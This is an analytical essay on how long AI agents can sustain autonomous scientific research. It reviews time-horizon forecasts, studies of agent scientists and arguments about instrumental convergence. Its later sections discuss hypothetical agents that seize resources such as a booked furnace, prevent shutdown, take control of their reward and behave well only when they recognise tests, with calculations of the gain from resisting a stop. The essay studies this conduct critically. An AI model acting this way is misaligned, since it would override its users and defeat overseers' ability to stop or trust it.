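One reason is that both treat the project as a single attempt that passes or fails at the end. In practice, people would divide the work and check it along the way. Suppose they split the 500 hours into 125 four-hour tasks, each with the half-life model's 84% chance of success. Without checks, the chance of getting all 125 right is still about 4 in 10 billion. If a perfect check catches every failure and the agent can retry each failed task up to twice, the chance rises to about 60%.

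Even unlimited retries are not enough if the check misses some failures. If it catches half of all failures, the chance of finishing a 125-stage project without a hidden error is about 1 in 80,000. The chance rises to about 10% if the check catches 90% of failures, and 79% if it catches 99%. These figures are only illustrations, because they assume that attempts are independent and that a single hidden error ruins the project. They suggest that a check good enough for a ten-stage project could be far too weak for one with 125 stages.

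METR's results already reflect agents' ability to find and fix their own mistakes during a task, so doing better than the curve requires something extra. This could be a measurement from an instrument or a chemist who reads the shortlist, and the projects with Maria had both.

Real research projects can also succeed in part. The A-Lab made some of its targets but failed at others, and in the TEMPO project a disproved proposal did not affect the discovery. Failure is normal even in successful human research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of the most active contributors, interviewed by METR, had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

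METR used this contest to test agents in a way that rewards partial progress. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, though it considers the figure very uncertain. Six models tried to improve an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only on budgets below a certain limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

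So an agent is more likely to succeed at a long project than the half-life model implies. However, an agent that avoids outright failure may still make less progress with each additional week.

### When could an agent do three months of work?

Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 500-hour one takes about five doublings. Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the earlier chart and seven months in METR's original estimate. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, so the dates below count from then.

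| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 500 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 20 months | January 2028 |
| 7 months | 35 months | April 2029 |

If the 50% horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026, it would reach 500 hours between December 2027 and roughly the end of 2028. If the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, it would need at least two more doublings to reach 500 hours, or another 7 to 14 months.

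The trend may not hold for that long. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts the growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent progress came from rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning. That spending can't keep growing as fast once it makes up a large share of all computing costs. Faisal's report suggests that growth in horizons had not slowed by November.

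A larger problem with applying the trend to science is that METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a computer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve working with other agents. An electrolyte search differs from these tasks in nearly all these ways. Horizons do track a large and real improvement in software work, so Witkin goes too far when he argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

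Measurements of everyday work at AI companies give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run models.

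These figures suggest a 50% horizon of around three hours, compared with METR's 16 or more. Part of the gap may be because METR times people who are new to a project, and they need longer for the same task than someone who knows the project well. With the same doubling times, a horizon of three hours in October 2026 would reach 500 hours between early 2029 and early 2031.

The growth rate at OpenAI is also open to dispute. In October, its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The 80% figure is probably more relevant to a long project, because a stage that fails half the time needs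 constant checking.

Published forecasts differ just as widely. Naam describes influential ones that imply agents will complete tasks worth years of human work as early as 2027. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says only that, if trends hold, agents may match people on difficult months-long research projects in under a decade. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That target is for research on AI itself, where most experiments run on computers. The same article reports that METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic found AI progress there had roughly doubled in speed. People still controlled the research, and most of the benefit came from using AI as an assistant.

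These dates don't apply directly to a chemistry laboratory, because time horizons don't include time spent waiting for experiments. If each of the 125 tasks in the earlier example needed a four-day experiment, like Adam's with yeast, and each experiment depended on the last, the project would take 500 days without any retries. A software agent can often repeat a failed step within minutes, but a laboratory agent has far fewer attempts, so it has to decide which failed experiments are worth repeating and which mean that the idea was wrong.

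## Can agents judge what is worth pursuing and what the evidence shows?

The agent in the electrolyte search has to judge whether a failed experiment means that the idea behind it was wrong, because no instrument can measure that. It also has to decide which questions to work on and whether to believe a surprising result.

An agent can use probability theory to work out how far a result should change a belief, but only if it can supply the right numbers. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that adding a little fluorine raises conductivity. It tests three samples and sees no improvement. With so few samples, the test would miss a real effect 70% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. The chance that the idea is right therefore falls only to about 42%, so an agent that drops the idea at this point is overestimating the evidence against it. The same result from a larger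 test that misses a real effect only 10% of the time would lower the chance to under 10%.

An agent can be too quick to believe a surprising result. Suppose it thinks a compound has a 1% chance of conducting ten times better than the current best, and then a measurement shows that it does. If the instrument would show this for 90% of compounds that really are that good, but also for 5% of ordinary ones because of badly shaped samples, the chance that the result is real is only about 15%. A second positive result from a fresh sample would raise it to about 77%. Measuring the same sample again would add almost nothing, because a badly shaped sample would produce the same error. These percentages all depend on the agent's judgement, and in a new area of chemistry it would mostly be guessing.

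### Station and the withheld findings

Agents have made some progress on questions without a score. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) took research questions from three neural-network papers selected for talks at a leading machine-learning conference. They gave agents each question and the materials for studying it, such as a trained model, but withheld the findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

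The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they choose their own directions, run experiments, write to one another and publish papers that later agents can read. Each run had six agents: three using Gemini 3.1 Pro, two using Claude Opus 4.8 and one using GPT-5.5. A run lasted 300 "ticks", and in each tick every active agent received an update and responded once. The agents had no internet access, and no person intervened. At the end, another agent combined the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

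Before the runs, Du and Chung had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted as recovered only if the report stated much the same finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored the reports. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of these judgements without knowing which system had produced which report, and agreed with 64.

Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent delegates work to others, recovered 15.4% with similar or more experiment time. AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used.

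| Question | Findings Station recovered most often | Findings it recovered least often | Overall | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network form plans? | Its internal activity reveals future moves: 99.1% | Altering that activity changes the plan: 60.5% | 75.8% | 19.2% |
| Do a few patterns explain a language model's outputs? | Such patterns exist: 100% | They can be used to predict or generate text: 18.5% | 70.4% | 37.0% |
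| How do networks with a running memory store and forget information? | Gradual forgetting in simple networks: 60.5% | Sudden forgetting in more complex ones: 7.4% | 41.9% | 11.1% |

In each case the agents did best on the first findings and worst on the later ones that built on them. The game-playing network, for example, solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The agents found signs of its plans almost every time, but they never found that it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

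These results are encouraging, with some reservations. The game-playing paper came out in April 2025, before the knowledge cutoffs of some of the models, so those models may have seen it in training. Du and Chung reply that the rival systems, and models asked directly, still failed to recover most of the findings. Chung also co-wrote the game-playing paper, on which Station scored highest. People had already chosen good questions and prepared the materials. An agent told to "find a better electrolyte" would have to do both itself.

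### How much of the persistence came from people?

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to Station to stop agents from abandoning difficult work. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that cannot run experiments or publish while it holds the role. Every other established agent must send it a proposal and commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 ticks. Under its instructions, the Supervisor may not suggest directions and must reject almost all early requests to change course, unless continuing is truly impossible.

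The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each established agent stop every 50 ticks and review its work as if it were an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes all these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses, because Du and Chung had found GPT agents more rigorous. The prompts include questions such as whether the agent has dismissed a whole method because of one failed run, or whether it has a plan for the next 60 ticks. One agent had been studying how the game-playing network represents walls, which never move. After its review, it applied the same analysis to the boxes, which matter much more for planning.

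When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the game-playing task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average time agents stayed with a direction also fell, from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. They kept looking for signs of plans in the network's activity and were less likely to test what those signs did. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two mechanisms. Still, 57.9% is about three times the best rival's score, so most of Station's lead must come from something else, perhaps its mix of models or its shared papers.

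Part of the agents' persistence therefore came from people, even though nobody intervened during the runs. Du and Chung knew how agents tend to fail and wrote rules and questions to prevent it. The 60-tick commitment also involves no judgement about whether a direction is good, so it stops an agent from leaving a promising idea too early but would keep it working on a hopeless one. In a simulation this wastes some computing time, but in the electrolyte search it might waste a month of furnace time on a compound that reacts with the electrode.

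### The pull of easy questions

Du and Chung call the tendency to choose easy questions over important ones the "streetlight effect", after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The effect was clearest in the study of networks with a running memory. The original paper explains how these networks store and then forget information, but the agents often worked on improving the networks' memory instead, which gave them a number to raise. Neither the Supervisor nor the reviews necessarily discouraged this work, since it was useful research, but it left the main question largely unanswered.

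One of the game-playing paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that went beyond its findings. Three quarters received only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dealt with minor details that would add little to an understanding of the main question. The agents made these proposals even though they had been asked repeatedly to think like an expert in the field. The ratings are one person's opinion, however, and an author may undervalue directions unlike their own.

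Tripling the length of the run made almost no measurable difference. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100 and 62.7% by tick 300, and the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the difference. The scoring counted only the kind of finding that impressed human reviewers, so the agents may have discovered other things in the last 200 ticks. An agent with this pattern could keep running experiments for a year after making most of its important discoveries in the first few months.

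Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that had no paper to match. One was how to stop models that interpret images from describing things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the output of one component in each of the last two layers raised a model's score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. When Du and Chung tested this on 1,000 other examples, the same model improved only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models improved too, one by almost 13 percentage points. So the effect seems real, but the agents' small test would have been a poor guide to its size.

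The other question was about "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. The agents found that the trait transferred best with an intermediate number of trainable parameters, and Nief and colleagues independently reported the same pattern. Lawrence Feng later showed that the pattern disappears if the learning rate is tuned for each parameter count and there is enough training data. The agents and the human researchers had both correctly observed a pattern that held only under their settings.

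### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a tougher standard. They took the main research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for computing and full internet access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, and researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the result.

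The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, repairs to rented computers and literature reviews that impressed the reviewers. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research.

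The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the original authors' early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested these ideas. One agent's task was to detect when new data differ too much from what a model for analysing tables can handle. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments and mostly artificial changes to the data. With more than 100 hours left, it then argued that no such detector could work, and spent the rest of its time defending that claim. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". It is the same mistake as giving up on fluorine after three samples and then concluding that no additive can help.

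The other agent studied the personas that language models adopt. It planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some basic positive results. The agents abandoned their ambitious ideas too quickly, then stayed too long with the weaker ones. They made many small corrections but never started over. David Africa, one of the reviewers, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

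A separate AI reviewer read each draft and did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One difficulty was that the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might eventually help train better researchers, since the reviewer was right to reject both papers. But the sample contained no good paper, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

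Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they published the reviews so that others could judge. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have led one to make its negative claim. When the team repeated that task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, the agent found better data but again ran weak experiments and made no original contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, whereas the first two agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

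The contrast with Station is smaller than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper, while Du and Chung gave credit for each finding recovered, and a report with 62.7% of a paper's findings might still fail a conference review. Station also enforced persistence more strictly. Kirgis and colleagues set a 48-hour minimum for exploration but let another agent waive it if the exploration seemed sufficient, whereas the agent in charge in Station had instructions to refuse waivers.

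### Do agents ignore their evidence?

Both studies mostly judged what agents produced, while *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents reached their results. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. In others, the agent had to find something hidden, such as which metals were dissolved in a sample, using a limited amount of liquid.

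They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the written records, or traces. A step could be a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update to a belief or a commitment to an answer. The model also marked how steps were connected, for instance where a result contradicted a hypothesis. The researchers searched the resulting diagram of each trace for particular patterns. For example, they counted a result as ignored evidence if no later step used it. People checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, slightly more than they agreed with each other.

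Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. In 53%, they stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. They used several independent tests to evaluate one hypothesis in only 7% of traces.

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored some evidence, not the share of results that agents ignored. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it had no reason to change its mind. Agents ignored evidence more often in tasks with a known procedure (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). In a routine procedure, an agent may be right to ignore a reading that looks normal.

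The written record is also an imperfect measure of what a model does. A model can use a result without mentioning it, which labelling would count as ignored evidence. It can also write that it has changed its mind and then continue as before, which labelling would count as a revised belief. But the text also affects what the model does next. Ríos-García and colleagues labelled only traces from a scaffold in which the model writes its reasoning before each action and reads it at the next step. If a contradiction never appears in that text, the model has to notice it again from the raw result. The percentages are therefore reasonable evidence that agents handle results carelessly, but not a precise measure of how often.

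Other results from the study don't depend on the labels. On the hardest versions of two hypothesis-testing tasks, even the best agent scored below 60%. When agents started partway through a successful earlier attempt, one or two good steps were enough to help on routine tasks, but on hypothesis-testing tasks and on planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that a good start doesn't prevent later mistakes in judgement, which matters for any plan to have people set up a project and then leave the agents to work alone.

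The models were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may handle evidence better, but the agents in the two rejected papers used newer models and made a similar error. One of them drew a sweeping conclusion from a few weak tests.

### Four challenges to autonomous discovery

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures come from how developers build and train these systems, and that larger models and better scaffolds won't fix them. The paper limits its argument to natural science, because in mathematics a computer can check a proof within seconds. It accepts that AI is already useful as a "co-scientist", with people responsible for at least part of the process. It gives four reasons for its position, using solid battery electrolytes as the main example.

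Their first concern is that AI steers research towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics by 4.6%. That study covers people using AI tools rather than agents, and fields with plenty of data may attract more of those people. Station offers more direct evidence, since its agents drifted towards a measurable goal by themselves. The Gemini project is a partial counterexample because, by most accounts, the system chose an original target, though people had told it where to look. Some developers deliberately leave such choices to people. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long research projects in which scientists pick the questions and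 step in when the work needs a change of strategy.

The second challenge is that published papers rarely describe failed experiments or the practical skills that make a procedure work. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures predicted successful syntheses better than experienced chemists did. Missing practical knowledge might explain the incompatible ingredients in the Gemini project, although the chemists who approved the plan also missed the problem. An agent can build its own record of failures, as the A-Lab did with its list of reactions, but a single laboratory would take a very long time to rediscover everything that a field has learned and not published.

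Bisht and colleagues' third argument is that training models to give answers people prefer makes their ideas too similar. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on about 100 papers, with ten answers per model for each paper. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models averaged 0.64, not far below the 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. Ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses. Taking one answer from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6.

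This is good evidence that asking several models adds less variety than one might hope, but weaker evidence about why. The models may agree because they learned from the same literature, or because everyone who reads a given paper thinks of similar next steps. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test models before and after the preference training and compare them with people. Bisht and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with their explanation.

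The TEMPO discovery shows that unusual ideas can still get tested, but it came from a laboratory that could run thousands of reactions. An electrolyte laboratory may make only a few samples a day. If its agents rank familiar families of compounds first, as Bisht and colleagues fear, the laboratory may never test the others.

The last challenge is testing and feedback. Most scientific benchmarks are scored on a single answer, so they can't show whether a system would change its next question after an unexpected result. Station and the two rejected papers are examples of the longer tests the field needs, although none of them involved a physical laboratory. Some systems already use physical results to guide later work. The A-Lab updated its record of reactions after each experiment, and the Chalmers team used data from a failed prediction to choose the next compound to test. Bisht and colleagues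 therefore go too far when they write that current systems have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the computer models behind their predictions. But people had built these kinds of revision into both systems, and it was the researchers who suspected that the A-Lab's stability calculation for one compound was wrong.

Bisht and colleagues are also too dismissive of better scaffolds. They rely on a finding by Ríos-García and colleagues that, of the variation in success the analysis could explain, differences in models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. The two papers share two senior authors, and Ríos-García and colleagues compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model writes down its actions. Neither had anything like Station's Supervisor or reviews, which together added almost 18 percentage points on one task.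 Scaffolds can evidently make agents more persistent, but none of these studies shows that a scaffold can make an agent good at choosing what to pursue.

As one remedy, Bisht and colleagues propose that agents keep an explicit record of their hypotheses, with a probability for each. As results arrive, the agent would update these probabilities and those of related hypotheses. It would add new hypotheses when something unexpected happens, and choose the experiment from which it would likely learn the most. After three failed samples, the record for fluorine would show 42% instead of "ruled out", and the agent could see that a larger test was still worthwhile. The agent would get that number right only if it knew how often three samples fail to show a real effect.

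## Why might a harmless scientific goal lead to unwanted actions?

An agent with good scientific judgement could still do things nobody wants. Suppose the electrolyte agent correctly works out that it needs more furnace time, sees that another group has booked the furnace for the week, and cancels the booking. Its instructions included nothing about the other group. The furnace was useful for finding an electrolyte, so getting access to it became an instrumental goal.

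Some researchers expect agents with very different tasks to develop a few of the same instrumental goals, because those goals help with almost any task. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If it is right, a chemist can't infer from an agent's harmless goal that its actions will be harmless.

### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known statement of the idea in 2012. For a scientific agent, the argument has four premises:

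- The agent aims at an outcome far in the future.
- Money, computing power, access and continued operation make almost any such outcome easier to reach.
- The agent plans well enough to find this out.
- Nothing else in the agent's aims outweighs the benefit of getting these things.

An agent that meets all four conditions has reason to seek money, computing power, access and continued operation, whether it is looking for a battery material or a cancer drug.

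In the electrolyte search, more computing power would let the agent calculate the properties of more candidates, and more money would buy purer ingredients. With wider access, it could order from suppliers without waiting for a chemist to approve each purchase. If someone switches it off, it can't continue the search. The agent could therefore seek resources and access and try to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't crave power or fear being switched off. It only needs to compare plans by how likely each one is to produce an electrolyte, and to predict correctly that plans with more furnace time do better.

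Most of the actions that a scientific goal leads to are ordinary. People who run laboratories also ask for money and equipment, and an agent that requests another week on the furnace is doing its job. Problems arise when taking something works better than asking for it, because a goal such as "find a compound that conducts at least 1 millisiemens per centimetre" includes nothing that favours asking over taking.

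So the agent's actions depend a lot on what else it cares about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that gave some weight to the other group's research would ask that group to swap weeks.

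The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example, which Thorstad quotes, of what could happen without such weights. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models understand people too well to follow an instruction so literally.

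This is good evidence against the crudest version of the worry, in which a machine does something terrible because it can't tell what people meant. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent would behave on a long project. GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, whereas the electrolyte agent would be deciding what to do about a furnace after six months of failed samples. Cancelling a booking is also much less obviously wrong than giving everyone cancer. Thorstad mainly criticizes the claim about disempowering humanity, and his criticism does little to weaken the more modest claim that agents will sometimes take things they shouldn't.

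### Why duration matters

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that someone stops the project, perhaps because the funding ends or the laboratory needs the equipment. The chance that a 12-month project runs to the end is 0.95^12, or about 54%. For a one-week task, it is about 99%. An agent that could prevent anyone from stopping its work would raise its chance of finishing by up to 46 percentage points on the 12-month project and by about 1 point on the one-week task.

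| How far ahead the agent aims | Chance that nobody stops it | Most it can gain by preventing a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 99.8% | 0.2 points |
| One week | 98.8% | 1.2 points |
| One month | 95% | 5 points |
| Three months | 86% | 14 points |
| One year | 54% | 46 points |
| Three years | 16% | 84 points |

The first column shows the agent's goal horizon, which can be much shorter than the project. An agent that never plans beyond the same evening would gain almost nothing by preventing a stop, even on a year-long project. The incentive also shrinks as the deadline approaches. With one month left in a year-long project, preventing a stop is worth only 5 points.

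A longer task can also give an agent more reason to acquire resources. If it takes two weeks to get access to a faster computer, an agent with a one-week task has no use for it, but an agent with a year-long task might save months.

The most important assumption in the table is that the agent values only success. Let *s* be the chance that nobody stops the project and *p* the chance that the agent succeeds if nobody does. Preventing a stop adds *p* × (1 − *s*) to its chance of success. If *p* is 20%, which is generous for a new material, the gain over a year falls from 46 points to about 9. Suppose the agent also dislikes disobeying the chemist, and considers one act of disobedience as bad as a 10-point drop in its chance of success. It would accept the stop, even with a year to go. A fairly small preference for obedience is enough in this case, but an agent with a better chance of success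 would need a stronger one.

The table also assumes that preventing a stop always works, but somebody might notice the attempt and end the project because of it. If the chance of this is *d*, the attempt leaves the agent better off only when *d* is less than 1 − *s*. The agent could accept a detection risk of up to 46% for the one-year project but only about 1% for the one-week task, where even loose supervision would make the attempt pointless.

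Finally, the calculation leaves out the chemist's reason for stopping the search. If she ends it because another laboratory has already found the material she needs, continuing achieves nothing for her. An agent that aimed at what she wanted would treat her decision as useful information. The calculation applies to an agent that pursues the goal exactly as she wrote it, however much circumstances have changed since then.

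### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. They begin with reinforcement learning, arguing that if people give a very capable agent the objective of maximising its reward and at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it. For example, suppose a chemist enters a reward whenever a sample conducts electricity well. The agent could earn more by making better samples, or by getting control of the computer where she enters the rewards.

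They argue that "long-term planning agents" have the same incentive, even if they don't learn from reward. The article defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Jakub Kraus gave this definition when he hosted Michael Cohen, the lead author, on the Center for AI Policy podcast. If people might get in the way of the goal, a plan that stops them will rank higher.

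On the podcast, Cohen listed the assumptions behind an earlier, more technical version of the argument about reward. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would be worthwhile. Experimenting with the signal must not have extreme drawbacks, and success must be possible. Cohen argues that under these assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably seize control of its reward and then keep defending it. The chance of an interruption never reaches zero, so more protection would always bring some benefit.

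Cohen doesn't claim that developers will inevitably build such an agent. He accepts that some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to make one that could escape human control but would choose not to. He also called the language models of the time weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. That is less true now, because developers spend much more on reinforcement learning.

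Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to show whether a sufficiently capable agent is dangerous. Testers can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape, so they have to fake one. An agent that believes the opportunity is real will reveal what it would do, but one that recognises the test has a reason to behave well, because developers will release it only if it passes. Cohen said that even hundreds of papers showing that a test works on the best agents of the day would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the test. He and his colleagues therefore want governments to stop developers from building agents this capable.

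The argument is a convincing warning against relying on tests alone, but it applies only to an agent that cares about what happens after the test. An agent that cared only about its current task would have no reason to protect its chances of being released later, although it might still behave well whenever it expected someone to check. The argument is also hard to refute by experiment, because a safe agent and a deceptive one would both pass. Passing should still count as some evidence of safety while agents can't reliably recognise tests, but it should count for less as they get better at recognising them.

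### What the mathematics proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace intuitions about instrumental convergence with a proof. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states the world can be in and actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward.

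In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can stay forever in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right room. Suppose these four are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and all other states are worth nothing. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will go to the state worth 4 and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers, and shutdown is worth 4 in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent avoids shutdown. It does so because shutdown is only one of the four options, even though nobody has given it a dislike of shutdown.

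Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any reward function, they considered all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where people can shut the agent down, at least half of these reassignments make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises "at least half" to "at least three quarters" for the example with the rooms.

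The first paper also defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for state *s*, and V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from there. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward that state has. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards.

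The discount rate plays a similar role to the goal horizon in the shutdown calculation. When γ is 0, only the agent's next step counts, so with random rewards of this kind, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal. The extra option in the right-hand room matters only to an agent that looks further ahead.

These results are about optimal policies, which the agents in laboratories don't have. Turner and colleagues note that trained policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to many other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. This makes the lack of optimality less of a problem, but the results still describe what happens across many possible agents, so a chemist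 can't use them alone to predict what the agent in her laboratory will do.

The word "most" is a bigger difficulty, because the theorem counts every reassignment of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. To show how odd this kind of counting can be, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

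The theorem also concerns an agent that aims at its reward by definition, whereas a trained language model may not. Developers use reward to adjust the model's parameters, and the resulting model may aim at something else or at nothing in particular. The theorem shows that an agent doesn't need human-like instincts to have a reason to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show whether training produces agents with that reason.

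### Does training on short tasks produce distant aims?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, but he doubts that training will produce dangerous long-term goals by default. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that developers will not train models on attempts that last a year, and put the maximum at perhaps "a week or a month". The host, Robert Wiblin, gives the current limit as a week in the show notes. These limits apply to a single attempt, and the whole training process can take much longer.

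Shah predicts that such a model will learn to get as much reward as it can by the end of the episode, which might include cheating and deception. However, training would not reward a plan to gain power over several years, because the plan would not pay off before the episode is scored. He thinks it is plausible enough that a tendency learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones to justify his own work on preventing it, but he doesn't think people should expect it.

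In the shutdown calculation, shortening the goal horizon to a week reduces the value of preventing a stop from 46 points to about 1. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about reward in its current episode. The episode ends before anyone opens the door, so the agent would have no reason to influence the world outside. Cohen and Shah seem to agree that a short horizon removes most of the incentive, but they differ on how much to worry about agents with long horizons. The answer depends partly on what a model trained on week-long episodes will aim at when someone gives it a year to work.

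A model trained on short episodes may still learn aims that extend beyond them. Suppose a developer rewards a model for getting programs to work within an hour. The model could learn to aim for a high score at the end of the hour, or it could learn to aim for working programs even after the hour ends. Both aims lead to the same behaviour during training, so both would earn the same reward. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls aims of the second kind "beyond-episode goals" and describes two ways a model might acquire one that makes it deceptive.

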